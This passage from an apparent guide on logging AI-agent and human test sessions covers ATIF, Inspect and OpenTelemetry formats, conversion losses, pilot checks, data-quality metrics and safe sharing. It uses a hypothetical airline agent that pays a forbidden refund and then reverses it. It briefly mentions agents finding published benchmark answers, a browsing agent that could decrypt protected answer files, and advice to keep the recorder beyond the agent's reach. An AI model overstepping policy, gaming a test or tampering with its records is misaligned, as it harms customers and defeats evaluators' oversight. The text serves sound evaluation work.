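| Universal Log Format | Giving researchers clear tables | People will analyze the data in statistics programs or deposit them in an archive |
| ETS data model | Scoring games and simulations | One organization is building both the game and the analysis |
| Evidence trace file | Delivering the evidence that scoring requires | A score depends on how someone worked, and different teams build the task and the scoring |

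A team can combine these choices. It could specify its evidence trace file first, have the game record those events in its own compact format, and then export tables for researchers and xAPI statements for a school's learning platform. Keeping the original log matters because each export may drop details. For example, if a learning record store cuts a duration to hundredths of a second, the store can't restore the lost digits.

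None of these formats is a good primary record of an AI agent's run. They have no standard fields for the exact input to a model call, a context compaction or the number of tokens, so evaluators would have to put most of the run into extensions that other people's tools can't interpret. Formats made for agents, such as Inspect's logs and ATIF, are a better starting point. xAPI is more useful for comparing people and agents on the same task. Evaluators could translate a student's click on "refund" and an agent's call to issue_refund into the same verb, provided both statements mean the money was refunded.

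## Formats for recording agent trajectories

Three formats made for AI agents have standard fields for what xAPI lacks, such as model calls and token counts:

- The Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF) stores a finished run in a file that different tools can read.
- Inspect's log format stores a whole evaluation, including the scores.
- OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI set out how a running service reports its model calls and tool calls. Companies use them mainly for monitoring.

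### ATIF

*Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* describes a log format from Harbor, a framework for running agent benchmarks, and lists the format's uses as debugging, visualization and two kinds of model training. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands each have their own log format, and Harbor can convert their logs to ATIF.

An ATIF file records one trajectory in JSON. It identifies the agent and lists the steps in order. Every step has a number, a source ("system", "user" or "agent") and a message. An agent step can also contain the agent's reasoning, its tool calls, an observation (what the tools returned) and metrics such as token counts and cost.

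Each tool call has an identifier, `tool_call_id`, and the result repeats it as `source_call_id`. If an agent opens two bookings in one step, an analyst can use the identifiers to match each result to its call.

In Run B, the agent paid a forbidden refund and reversed it 40 seconds later. Those two actions could look like this in ATIF:

```json
[
  {
    "step_id": 2,
    "timestamp": "2026-12-01T10:00:12Z",
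    "source": "agent",
    "message": "Issuing the refund.",
    "tool_calls": [{
      "tool_call_id": "call_1",
      "function_name": "issue_refund",
      "arguments": { "booking": "R17", "amount_usd": 240 }
    }],
    "observation": { "results": [{
      "source_call_id": "call_1",
      "content": "Refund completed"
    }]}
  },
  {
    "step_id": 3,
    "timestamp": "2026-12-01T10:00:52Z",
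    "source": "agent",
    "message": "Reversing the refund.",
    "tool_calls": [{
      "tool_call_id": "call_2",
      "function_name": "reverse_refund",
      "arguments": { "booking": "R17", "amount_usd": 240 }
    }],
    "observation": { "results": [{
      "source_call_id": "call_2",
      "content": "Refund reversed"
    }]}
  }
]
```

The complete file would also include the agent's name, the ATIF version, the customer's request as step 1, and the agent's refusal as step 4.

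These steps show the payment and its reversal, but they don't show that the payment broke the policy, because they leave out the age of the booking. The step for the second tool call also has only one timestamp, although the model finished writing the call at 51.0 seconds and the payment system finished at 52.0. This example uses the later time. Another developer might use the earlier one, and there is no field to record which was used.

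The Go programming language team's code for reading ATIF files (2026) lists every field and shows which ones a file can omit. In NVIDIA's documentation, a step's timestamp, observation and metrics are likewise optional.

| What an analyst may need | Place in ATIF |
|---|---|
| Number, source and message of each step | Required |
| Name and arguments of a tool call | Required for every call the file lists |
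| Time of a step | Optional |
| Result of a tool call | Optional |
| Tool definitions, reasoning text, token counts | Optional |
| Start and end of a tool call | No standard field |
| Environment state, such as balances before and after a refund | No standard field |
| Date in the simulated world | No standard field |
| Limits on the run, and the grade | No standard field |

Developers can put anything else in a custom field called `extra`, which is available at nearly every level of the file. For example, two of NVIDIA's toolkits use it to record the timing of calls. But another team's software won't be able to interpret this custom data.

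Some of the missing information may be in other files. According to Transluce, Harbor's folder for each run stores the agent's output, the verifier's output, the configuration and the result separately. Sharing only the trajectory file therefore leaves out the grade.

### Sub-agents and copied steps

When an agent delegates work to a sub-agent, the result recorded in its own trajectory can include a reference to the sub-agent's trajectory. The sub-agent's trajectory can be a separate file or, since version 1.7, part of the parent's file, where the reference identifies it by `trajectory_id`. If a sub-agent issues a refund, the refund appears in the sub-agent's steps, so analysts can see which agent issued it.

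ATIF can also record a context compaction, in which a summary replaces earlier messages. In one of Go's sample files, a system step records the compaction and links to the trajectory of the sub-agent that wrote the summary. The sub-agent had to read the earlier steps, so its file repeats them. Each repeated step sets `is_copied_context` to true and omits the token counts, which are already in the parent's file. A program that doesn't check this field could count the same refund twice.

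Another field, `llm_call_count`, counts the model calls behind a step. Arize, a company that makes monitoring tools for AI systems, interprets a zero to mean that the scaffold carried out the step without the model. If the airline's scaffold opens every booking automatically, analysts can use this field to avoid giving the agent credit for checking it.

A long run may span several files. Harbor can split a session into separate files when the agent's context window fills up. An analyst who receives only the first file might think the agent stopped early.

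### The validator and the current version

Harbor provides a validator that checks whether a file follows the rules. It tests that:

- required fields are present and have the right type
- step numbers run in order from 1
- timestamps are in the standard ISO 8601 format
- results refer to tool calls that exist
- fields reserved for agents appear only on agents' steps

The latest version of ATIF appears to be 1.8, which the independent Python package *atif* implemented in October 2026. Arize's converter accepts versions 1.0 to 1.7 and doesn't support the audio fields in 1.8. NVIDIA's *Module atif* describes an exporter that writes version 1.7. Every file includes its version number, which analysts should check before assuming that a missing field means nothing happened.

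### Inspect's logs

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) designed Inspect to run evaluations, and Inspect's log includes much that ATIF leaves to other files. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* describes a header that records the task, model, settings and package versions. The header also records the version of the evaluation's code and whether that code had uncommitted changes. Without that last detail, someone could rerun the recorded version and unknowingly test different code.

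Below the header are the samples. In Inspect, a sample is one item from the dataset, and an epoch is one attempt at it. The airline's three runs would therefore be one sample with three epochs. Each attempt has its own record, with the conversation, the expected answer, the scores, any error, and a list of events:

| Event | What it records |
|---|---|
| Model | Input messages, available tools, settings, output and retries |
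| Tool | Identifier, function, arguments, result, error, and start and completion times |
| State | Changes to the harness's working record of the task |
| Store | Changes to data that the evaluation's code keeps during the run |
| Sandbox | Commands, file reads and file writes |
| Sample limit | The kind of limit that stopped the run, and its value |
| Approval | Whether a person or program allowed, changed or rejected a tool call |

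The tool event for the reversal in Run B would include both 51.0 and 52.0 seconds, so an analyst wouldn't have to guess which time the timestamp referred to.

The "state" in "state event" doesn't refer to the airline's database. If the task's author keeps the simulated database in Inspect's store, store events can record changes to its balances. If the database runs as a separate program in the sandbox, the log may contain only the command that changed it. The author can then add the balances with an info event, which accepts any data.

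A model event in Inspect lists the input messages, but the raw request sent to the provider is a separate record. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect by default saves raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. Evaluators who need all of them have to turn on an option before the run.

Some fields record how people intervene in evaluations. An operator can change a limit during a run, and the log records the new value, who changed it, when, and why. If a reviewer corrects a score, Inspect recomputes the overall results by default and keeps the original score and the reviewer's reason, so a reader can tell why a published figure differs from the original one.

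By default, Inspect saves all this in an `.eval` file, a zip archive from which a program can load one sample at a time. The file is typically an eighth the size of the same log in plain JSON. People can't read it in a text editor, but Inspect has a viewer and a command that prints any log as JSON.

### OpenTelemetry for live services

Evaluators usually read logs after a run, but companies with agents in service want to know immediately if one slows down or starts to fail. OpenTelemetry is an open project that standardizes how software reports its activity, and many companies use it for their websites and databases. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* opens with an agent that takes 45 seconds to answer a simple question, a delay that could come from the model, a slow tool or repeated retries.

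To find the cause, engineers look at a trace, which is a tree of spans. The conventions define three main kinds for agents:

- `invoke_agent` covers the agent's work on a request.
- `chat` covers one model call.
- `execute_tool` covers one tool call.

In Run B, the `chat` span for the reversal would last from 12.0 to 51.0 seconds and the `execute_tool` span from 51.0 to 52.0, so an engineer would immediately see that the payment system didn't cause the delay. The `chat` span includes 35 seconds of waiting and retrying because it should cover the whole operation, including automatic retries, as *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) explains. If a developer starts a new span for each attempt, the successful call looks fast because its duration leaves out the waiting.

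The conventions also specify that input token counts include cached tokens, because providers count these differently. Suppose a model call has 10,000 input tokens, of which 9,000 come from a cache of text that the provider has already processed. OpenAI's input field would show 10,000, while Anthropic's would show 1,000, with the cached tokens reported separately. Both should be logged as 10,000. A developer who copies Anthropic's number without converting it would log only a tenth of the call's input tokens.

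Prompts, replies and tool arguments are not recorded by default because they can contain personal data and take up a lot of space. With the default settings, the trace of Run B would show that the agent called tools and how long the calls took, but not the booking number or the amount. That is enough to investigate a delay but not to tell whether the agent followed the refund policy.

Evaluators who turn on content recording should check that all of the content arrives. Arize warns that in sessions of roughly 16 turns or more with many tool calls, the repeated conversation history can exceed the size limits on a span's fields. The monitoring system may then truncate or reject the data.

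Companies also tend to keep only a sample of their traces. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026) lists it as an advantage that a company's existing sampling and redaction rules automatically apply to spans for AI calls. This is a danger for anyone searching the same traces for rare forbidden refunds, because the rules may discard the runs or remove the text that would reveal them.

The conventions aren't finished. They moved to their own repository in June 2026, and Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports no official release there as of August 21. In early December, Holloran reported that everything in the repository was still marked "Development", which means field names can change.

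Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, software that uses version 1.36.0 or earlier of the conventions should not change what it sends by default, and should offer the newest version as an option. This keeps dashboards from breaking without warning, but two services can both follow the conventions and use different field names. Evaluators should therefore record which version each service used.

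### What conversion loses

An evaluator who receives logs in one format and has tools for another will probably convert them. NVIDIA documents this step by step for NeMo Relay, a toolkit that collects events from running agents and can export them to ATIF:

| Event in NeMo Relay | What the exporter does |
|---|---|
| A model call starts | Adds a user step if the user has said something new |
| A model call ends | Adds an agent step with the response and any tool calls |
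| A tool starts | Skips the event |
| A tool ends | Adds the result to the agent's step, matched by identifier |
| A mark, which notes something at one moment | Skips the event |
| A scope, which groups related work, starts or ends | Skips the event |

The exporter can still list every tool call because it takes them from the model's output. But if the run crashes while a payment tool is running, the ATIF file shows a tool call without a result, just as it would if the tool had never started. The original events show a start without an end, so evaluators can tell that money may have moved.

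Skipping marks during export could be worse for the airline. If its developers used a mark to record the balance after each payment, the exported file would omit the balances that a state check needs, even though the original log would contain them. The exporter can preserve call timing and the relationships between calls in `extra`, but an analyst's tools must be set up to read that field.

Converting ATIF to OpenTelemetry causes a different problem, because spans need durations and ATIF has only timestamps. Arize's converter assigns zero duration to any model call or tool call without a measured one, and it labels the model's input as "reconstructed". For Run B's reversal, it would show a 40-second step containing a model call and a tool call, each with zero duration. The zeros look odd, but invented durations would be worse because an analyst might believe them. An engineer still couldn't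 tell from the converted trace that the agent spent 35 seconds waiting.

Harbor can also load one agent's ATIF trajectory into a different agent, which then continues from that point. According to its documentation, the conversion may omit system messages, images and other details. If the airline's refund policy was in a system message, the second agent might start without it, which would make a comparison between the two agents unfair. Loading an agent's original session file avoids these losses but works only with the same agent. Neither method restores the files in the sandbox.

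### Valid files without the evidence

As with xAPI, a valid ATIF file can lack the evidence needed to support a claim. Tool calls are optional, so a file with only the customer's request and the agent's refusal is valid. An exporter that dropped every tool call could produce the same valid file for all three runs.

Harbor's validator may also miss a smaller gap, a tool call with no result. It checks that each result refers to a real tool call, but its documentation doesn't list the reverse check.

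A file can also fail validation and still contain everything an analyst needs. One of Harbor's sample errors is a file whose step numbers start at 0 instead of 1. That would break some tools, but an analyst could still tell that the agent paid before it checked.

NVIDIA's *nat.atif* follows Harbor's design but relaxes some of its rules, so a file that passes validation in *nat.atif* may fail validation in Harbor.

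OpenTelemetry has a similar tool called Weaver. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents write the code that makes other software report its activity, and use Weaver to check the results against the conventions. Engineers review the plan and the finished code. This could make correct telemetry much easier to produce. But the conventions omit tool arguments by default, so telemetry can conform to them and still lack booking numbers.

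Evaluators therefore need a second set of checks based on their own evidence rules. For the claim that the agent never pays a forbidden refund, a program could reject any run in which the log omits a payment's result, the booking's age, or the balance before or after the payment. A general validator can't include these checks because they differ from one evaluation to the next.

### How purpose shapes the fields

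Many of the differences between formats make sense once it is clear who will read the files.

| Format | Main purposes | Fields that serve them | Likely gap for an evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATIF | Debugging, training and exchange between tools | Token identifiers, token probabilities, marks on copied steps | Tool timing, environment changes, grade |
| Inspect | Running and reviewing evaluations | Scores, limits, attempts, version of the code | Changes in an outside database |
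| OpenTelemetry | Monitoring live services | Durations, errors, token counts | Prompts, arguments and results, which are off by default |

Version 1.3 of ATIF added token identifiers for reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own actions. The training software needs the exact tokens the model wrote, and the text alone may not reveal them because the same text can sometimes be divided into tokens in more than one way. Version 1.4 added identifiers for the input tokens. An evaluator can use these to recover what the model received after a compaction, if someone saved them and the model's tokenizer is available.

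Other formats have narrower purposes. Letta (2026) introduced one for agents that read their own past sessions and form memories from them. Every token of metadata costs money and takes up some of the agent's attention, so the format keeps metadata to a minimum. Letta describes ATIF, by contrast, as meant for "full-fidelity replay and benchmarking". This overstates what ATIF can do if replay includes the environment, because an ATIF file doesn't contain the sandbox's files.

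In a Nous Research format for training data, every entry records how many times the agent used each available tool, with zero as the default. For Run C, in which the agent never opened the booking, the entry would show zero booking lookups. Like a missing event, this zero wouldn't prove that no lookup happened, because it would also appear if the software had failed to count one.

### One shared format, and when

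Comments in Go's code describe ATIF as a solution to "the problem of competing log formats". Part of the problem is the number of converters needed. If six agents each have their own format and four analysis tools need to read them all, developers have to write 6 × 4 = 24 converters. With a shared format, they need 6 + 4 = 10, one for each agent and each tool.

Kirgis and colleagues also argue on scientific grounds that log analysis can't be reliable and reproducible unless logging formats work together. If two teams disagree about how often agents give in to a customer's pressure, they should be able to run the same scanner on each other's logs. Otherwise, the disagreement might come from the format converters.

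They also see a short-term benefit in having many formats. New tools for log analysis appeared throughout 2025, and they think the variety helps the field avoid settling too soon on an inferior approach. ATIF's history supports this view, because the format added embedded sub-agents only in version 1.7, which Arize's software supported from May 2026. If everyone had committed permanently to version 1.4, developers would have had to keep sub-agents in separate files or invent their own way of embedding them.

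The same history suggests that a shared format can keep changing. Most of the additions Harbor lists up to version 1.4 are optional fields, which older files can omit. The greater risk is probably that a format becomes so widespread that people stop recording what it has no place for. An evaluator who treats ATIF as the complete record may never ask for the balances before and after a refund.

Evaluators can get most of the benefit of ATIF now by keeping the harness's original log and exporting an ATIF copy for other people's tools. They should save the converter's version number with both files so that someone can later tell a conversion error from something the agent did.

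Some of the missing fields seem ready to standardize. Developers already record the start and end of tool calls in `extra`, so a standard field would mostly require them to agree on names. Environment state will be harder to standardize, because changes to a database, a file system and a screen each need a different description, and benchmark designers still disagree about which changes should count.

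## Testing, storing and sharing logs

Evaluators need to test whether a log will support their claims before they collect real data, because format validators don't check this. Kirgis and colleagues describe missing context, such as instructions, actions or outcomes, as the most common obstacle to log analysis. A developer can often fix such a gap with a few lines of code during a pilot, but can't recover the missing data after the evaluation.

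### Trying out the log on known sessions

A test plan can start with scripted sessions, in which the evaluators know every action in advance. For a test taken by people, a tester follows a written list of clicks. For an agent, a small program takes the model's place and returns a fixed list of tool calls, and fixed messages replace the simulated customer. The evaluators then compare the log with the script:

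| Script | Log |
|---|---|
| get_booking(R17) | get_booking(R17) |
| get_policy(refunds) | (nothing) |
| issue_refund(R17, 240) | issue_refund(R17, 240) |
| (nothing) | issue_refund(R17, 240) |
| reverse_refund(R17, 240) | reverse_refund(R17, 240) |
| Decline | Decline |

The policy lookup is missing, perhaps because the software records changes but not reads. The software may have logged one refund twice, or the airline may have paid twice. The airline's balance would show which happened. If it started and ended at 1,000 dollars, there was only one refund. Two refunds and one reversal would leave 1,000 − 480 + 240 = 760 dollars.

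The script should include every type of event in the specification and anything else the evaluators assume the software records. According to the OECD's *What log files are and why they are useful*, the software for PIAAC, the survey of adult skills, logged only interactions that the test screen had to send to the server. The screen handled scrolling and mouse movements itself, so the log omitted them. A scripted session that included scrolling would reveal the omission in minutes.

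Next, the evaluators recompute each score from the log alone and compare it with the score the harness recorded. The scripts should include some that a correct grader would fail. Otherwise, a grader that passes everything would match the recomputed scores perfectly.

Other sessions should go wrong on purpose:

- Kill the harness while the payment tool is running. The log should keep everything up to that moment and show a payment that started but has no result.
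- Make a tool hang until the run times out. The log should show which limit ended the run.
- Return a rate-limit error instead of the model's reply. The log should show an infrastructure failure, not a wrong answer.
- Stop the agent before it does anything. The log should show an empty run and its grade. On booking R17, doing nothing leaves the database in exactly the right state, so this session also tests whether the grader requires a reply.

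The third case comes from HAL, a project that ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*). Some agents that hit a provider's rate limit neither retried nor reported the error. When this happens, evaluation software marks the missing answers as incorrect.

Someone who didn't build the system should then try to reconstruct a session. The evaluators give this person the log and its documentation, and ask what the customer wanted, what the agent looked up, and what changed in the database. Every question the person has to ask the developers points to a missing field or explanation. A developer who already knows which website "unit10page14" stands for may never notice that the log doesn't include this information.

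The last step is to compute a planned indicator from pilot data. For the rule that the agent checks before it acts, the scripted version of Run A should pass and those of Runs B and C should fail. Real pilot runs then show whether the indicator varies enough to be useful. On SciCode, the benchmark of scientific programming, Kapoor and colleagues found tool failures in 97.7 percent of unsuccessful runs and in every successful one, so the indicator couldn't help explain which runs succeeded.

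Pilot logs can also expose faults in the evaluation itself. HAL used an agent from τ-Bench's official code whose instructions included worked examples, some of which were actual test tasks. The team discovered this through automated log analysis, but only after spending about $1,000 on runs that it had to discard. The examples were part of the agent's input, so a careful reader of a single pilot log might have caught them.

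Whatever the tests show, the recorder should run outside anything the agent can alter.

### Common faults and their signs

A log that works in a pilot can still develop faults when hundreds of runs write to it at once. Most faults leave signs that a program can look for:

| Fault | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| Missing events | Gaps in the sequence numbers, a result without a call, or a change in the database that no event explains |
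| Duplicated events | The same event identifier twice |
| Misordered events | Timestamps that run backward when the events are sorted by sequence number, or a result before its call |
| Truncated events | Many texts that stop at exactly the same length, or JSON that a program can't read |
| Wrong timestamps | Negative durations, dates in 1970 or in the future, or two computers that differ by a whole number of hours |
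| Coarse timestamps | Times that all end in zeros, and many events at the same instant |

Gaps in sequence numbers reveal only the events that the software numbered and then lost. If the software isn't programmed to log policy lookups, for example, they leave no gap. Losing the last events of a run leaves no gap either, so each run should end with an event that gives the total count.

Duplicates often arise when a program sends an event, gets no confirmation, and sends it again. If the program gave the event its identifier before the first attempt, an analyst can safely delete the second copy. Without identifiers, the analyst can't tell a resent event from a second click.

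The most systematic work on timestamps comes from process mining, which reconstructs how organizations work from their event logs. *Enhancing Event Log Quality*, by Fischer, Goel and colleagues, defines 15 metrics, each scored from 0 to 1. In the paper, a trace is the sequence of events in one case, such as one patient's hospital stay. An activity is a named step, usually with a start event and an end event.

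| Dimension | Metric | Level | What it flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Infrequent event ordering | Trace | Events in an order that is rare in other traces |
| Accuracy | Overlapping events per resource | Trace | A person or machine that starts one activity before finishing the last |
| Accuracy | Future entry | Event | A date in the future |
| Accuracy | Precision | Event | A coarse time, such as one recorded only to the hour |
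| Completeness | Missing trace | Log | An unusually long gap between the starts of two traces |
| Completeness | Missing activity | Trace | The absence of a step that normally follows another |
| Completeness | Missing event | Activity | A start without an end, or an end without a start |
| Completeness | Missing timestamp | Event | No time, or one before 1971, since many systems turn empty times into 1970 |
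| Consistency | Mixed granularity of the log | Log | Some events timed more finely than others |
| Consistency | Format | Log | A mixture of day-month and month-day dates |
| Consistency | Mixed granularity of traces | Trace | Finer and coarser times within one trace |
| Consistency | Mixed granularity of activities | Activity | Finer and coarser times for the same kind of activity |
| Uniqueness | Duplicates within log | Log | Events in different traces with the same timestamp |
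| Uniqueness | Duplicates within trace | Trace | Different activities in one trace with the same timestamp |
| Uniqueness | Duplicates within activity | Activity | Repeated events for one activity with the same timestamp |

Mixed timestamp granularity can reverse the order of events. Suppose a hospital's computer records an admission at 10:23:12, and a doctor's later examination is logged only to the hour, as 10:00:00. When the log is sorted by time, the examination comes before the admission.

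The precision score shows how the metrics work. For each of k events, a program counts how many finer units of time the timestamp leaves out, calls this n, and computes:

precision = (1 − (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ) / 6k)²

If every event is timed to the second, only milliseconds are missing, and the score is (1 − 1/6)² ≈ 0.69. If the times stop at the hour, minutes, seconds and milliseconds are missing, and the score is 0.25. By default, the software labels scores above 0.75 as high and scores below 0.25 as low. A log timed to the second therefore counts as medium, though it would be precise enough to show that Run B's refund stood for 40 seconds.

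Fischer and colleagues tried an early version of their score on a university's records of 2,090 progress reports by doctoral students. Missing events affected only 1.26 percent of all events, which gave a score of (1 − 0.0126)⁴ ≈ 0.951. But someone who knew the data objected that 12.85 percent of the traces had an event missing. The revised rule also counts affected traces, which lowered the score to 0.741. Similarly, if each agent run has 40 events and the software loses one from every run, only 2.5 percent of events are lost, but all of the runs may be spoiled. Evaluators should therefore report both the percentage of events missing and the percentage of runs affected.

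The revised software met the researchers' minimum agreement with outside experts, a coefficient of 0.667, on three logs, but only narrowly on two of them. The coefficients were 0.670, 0.890 and 0.692.

Some of the metrics would raise false alarms on agent logs because they assume that a process normally follows a routine. Paying before checking is an infrequent order of events, but in Run B it is the behavior the evaluators want to find, not a recording error. Parallel tool calls produce overlapping events, and a simulated airline may use future dates. The software lets users switch off metrics that don't fit or give them less weight.

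Checks like these can continue during data collection. In the third round of PIAAC in the United States, survey managers had dashboards that drew on logs from interviewers' computers. The dashboards flagged problems early enough to correct them, such as interviews at unlikely hours and tests completed improbably fast.

### Runs that don't finish

Analysts can safely drop runs logged as crashed or timed out only if those runs resemble the completed ones, and often they don't. Long conversations have more time to crash, and they may also be the difficult ones.

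In HAL's results on AssistantBench, a benchmark of web tasks, Kapoor and colleagues flagged a crash or similar barrier in 56 percent of unsuccessful runs and 2 percent of successful ones. If 35 of 100 runs succeeded, deleting the flagged runs would remove about 37 failures and one success, raising the success rate from 35 percent to 34/62, or 55 percent.

The higher figure may still be right. The rubric flagged only runs without a final answer, so most of the runs it flagged were bound to be failed ones. Some of those agents might have succeeded in a working browser, but nobody knows how many. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent might get past one error only to meet another, and that to find out, they would have to restore each run to the point of failure, correct the error and continue.

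When evaluators can't do this, they can report a range of possible success rates. If 80 of 100 runs finish and 60 of those pass, the success rate among finished runs is 75 percent. If all 100 had finished, the rate would have been between 60 percent (if every incomplete run had failed) and 80 percent (if every one had passed). Evaluators can safely conclude that one model outperforms another only if that holds for all values in both models' ranges. Otherwise, a slow model that times out on hard tasks would get a higher score from having its timeouts deleted.

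Incomplete runs also matter for safety claims. If Run B had crashed at 30 seconds, the log would contain a forbidden refund that nobody had reversed. The refund would be a violation even if the agent never replied to the customer.

Rerunning failed attempts can introduce a similar bias, because an agent that causes its own crashes gets extra chances. Evaluators can decide beforehand which errors, such as an outage at the model provider, justify a rerun, and keep the log of the first attempt. They should then publish the number of incomplete runs for each model, with the causes.

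### Storage and recovery

Published evaluations show roughly how much space logs need. HAL's 21,730 runs produced over 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, or about 115,000 tokens per run. At roughly four characters per token, the total is about 10 gigabytes of text, and storing it costs very little compared with the $40,000 spent on the runs. PIAAC's release contains more than 200,000 files from about 60,000 respondents, but according to the OECD, only a fraction of the files' size is information specific to each respondent.

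When a log saves the full input of every model call, most of the log is repeated conversation. UK AISI updated its evaluation harness, Inspect, to remove repeated messages and use a new compression method. These changes cut logs of typical agent benchmarks to about a tenth of their previous size, with greater savings for longer tasks. Older analysis tools may be unable to read the condensed files, so evaluators should update their tools before converting an archive.

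*Soei* (2026) describes a system for recording the work of coding agents. It reports that the system reduced five months of one developer's agent activity from 76.1 to 15.2 megabytes, in a ledger that makes later tampering detectable. Checking the ledger took a third of a second. Records of that size are inexpensive to keep permanently, though evaluators would first need to check that the condensed version keeps the fields they use.

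A crash can destroy any data the software hasn't yet written to permanent storage. Inspect still writes a log when an evaluation fails or someone interrupts it, and a retry can reuse the finished samples. The retry creates a new file and leaves the original unchanged. How much survives a crash depends partly on how many samples run at once. If 100 are running, few may have finished before the crash, whereas samples run in smaller groups would have finished and been logged steadily.

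To reuse finished samples, Inspect must match each one to the right task. If tasks are numbered by their position in the dataset, shuffling the dataset between attempts can match samples to the wrong tasks. Inspect won't reuse samples if it detects that its own shuffle function was used, but it can't detect every other way of shuffling. Each task should therefore have a permanent identifier.

### Versions to keep with the log

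An archived log is much less useful if nobody can tell what produced it. Evaluators should store it with the versions of the model, scaffold, environment and grader. They can also keep the scaffold's code, a copy of the starting environment, and the grader with its answer key. UK AISI provides a command that extracts a run's configuration from an Inspect log in a form that can be used to rerun the same evaluation.

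Evaluators who use a hosted model can keep only its name, and the name may be misleading. On the day DeepSeek released an updated version of R1, the hosting company Together AI began serving it under the old version's name, so runs from before and after the switch appear to test the same model. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to various hosts, could by default send one call to a version of a model stored in 4-bit numbers and the next to a more precise 8-bit version. Kapoor and colleagues encountered both problems while running HAL.

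The log should therefore record each call's host and date, and the numerical precision if the host discloses it. Inspect also saves the provider's identifier for each response, so evaluators can ask the provider about a specific call.

Digital fingerprints (hashes) can protect the rest of the archive. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), which proposes a portable format for agent evaluations, acknowledges that its current reports are unsigned files that anyone handling them could edit. Its developers plan to add a signature on the report and hashes of the evaluation's specification, the agent's code version and the model identifiers. An outside evaluator could then confirm that a result belongs to the stated version of the agent. But hashing the model's identifier would not have exposed Together AI's switch, because the identifier stayed the same.

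*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026), a paper on how agents succeed, sets out checks to run before a release. The release stops if a file is missing, or if its hash or number of records has changed. Every number in the main paper must match a stored field, and a program must be able to rebuild the paper's tables from the individual records. Readers can then trace a published score back to the runs behind it.

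### Sharing logs of people

A log of someone taking a test is personal data. It shows what they got wrong, how long they hesitated and when they gave up. Linked to their age, education and job, it could embarrass them if someone worked out who they were.

PIAAC handles this by offering different files to different users. Maehler and Konradt explain that public use files are freely available and therefore highly anonymized, while scientific use files contain more detailed variables and are only for research. The log files from the first round, which cover 17 countries, are public. The OECD's *PIAAC Log Files* states that these logs omit anything that could identify a respondent but are otherwise complete. Each respondent has a code that links their log to their answers and background data in the other public files.

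More recent data have tighter controls. According to *PIAAC data*, many countries asked the OECD to remove or coarsen some variables in the public files released in December 2024, to comply with data protection rules. Coarsening might mean replacing an exact age with a range. Approved researchers can analyze restricted files through a remote service. For Germany, GESIS's *Research data center for data on adult education* offers a scientific use file that includes many of the variables missing from the public file.

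A log can still be traced to a person after names are removed, because exact timings are almost unique to each session. Anyone who has another copy of the log with names attached could match the two. Analysts used the same near-uniqueness to catch fabricated interviews in PIAAC. Rounding the times would reduce the risk of tracing but ruin some indicators based on short durations. The best compromise is probably to offer a public file with rounded times and a restricted file with exact ones.

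### Sharing logs of agents

A benchmark log can be risky to publish even if it contains no personal data. The agent's messages often include the answer to the task, which a future model might see in training or a web-browsing agent might find during a test. On AssistantBench, HAL's team counted eight cases of agents finding published answers. Logs can also reveal a company's prompts and tools, which it may regard as trade secrets.

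If real users or working systems were involved, there are secrets to protect as well. The developers of *Soei* searched their raw agent logs for text that looked like passwords or access keys. They found it in 1,326 records from 16 of 45 sessions:

| Where the text appeared | Records |
|---|---|
| Messages from people | 44 |
| Messages from agents | 654 |
| Arguments of tool calls | 628 |

Deleting the human messages would have removed only 3 percent of these records, because the agents repeated the secrets and passed them to tools. With a filter running before storage, a search of the ledger found no matches. The ledger could still contain secrets, because a search for familiar patterns will miss a password that looks like an ordinary word. Any key that has appeared in a log needs replacing, even if someone later deletes the log.

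Redaction can remove evidence as well as secrets. If a filter replaces every booking number with "[removed]", nobody can tell whether the agent opened the right booking. Replacing a booking number such as R17 with the same invented label throughout the log lets a reviewer check this. *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026) warns that hashes can still link a record to its source. If booking numbers are short, someone could hash every possible number and see which one matches. The paper also recommends storing only the text an audit needs, restricting access to raw logs, and setting a date for deleting personal or confidential documents.

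Kirgis and colleagues expect developers to object to publishing logs over contamination, trade secrets and privacy. They propose anonymizing logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access. A more limited option is to publish the result and test conditions for each task without the full transcript. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that openness can even help against contamination, because developers who know which questions belong to a benchmark can filter them out of their training data. Openness helps in this way only if developers choose to do that filtering.

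Kirgis and colleagues report that the leaderboards SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun to release logs alongside scores. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) goes further, offering complete traces with every model call. It now includes 26,597 runs, up from 21,730 in the HAL paper, but has paused adding new models while the team studies reliability.

| | PIAAC's public logs | HAL's traces |
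|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 60,000 respondents in 17 countries | 26,597 runs on nine benchmarks |
| Main risk | Someone identifies a respondent | Answers reach a model in training or during a test |
| Protection | Removal of identifying information | Encryption, with a public script to undo it |

HAL's encryption is meant to stop programs that automatically collect text from the web. People can still read the files because the instructions for decrypting them are on the same website, but an agent that can browse the web and run commands could follow those instructions too. Controlled access would protect the answers better, but it would also keep out researchers without approval.

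The two situations overlap more than the table shows. The OECD keeps most PIAAC questions confidential so that future respondents can't see them, and researchers must submit a detailed proposal to see some of them. Logs from a deployed airline agent would need both kinds of protection because they would contain customers' details and material for future tests.

People who receive a shared log should also be careful, because retrying an evaluation from an Inspect log runs the code that the log names. UK AISI advises people to retry only from logs they trust. Reading or viewing a log doesn't run that code.

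## Turning logs into evidence about scores

Analysts can extract evidence from a finished log in two main ways. When the evidence is in structured events, such as a completed refund, they can write an evidence rule as a short program. When it is in free text, such as an agent's reasons for giving up, they need a scanner that can interpret language, usually a language model with a rubric. A program takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same log, but it can use only what the software recorded in separate fields.

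### If-then rules in Physics Playground

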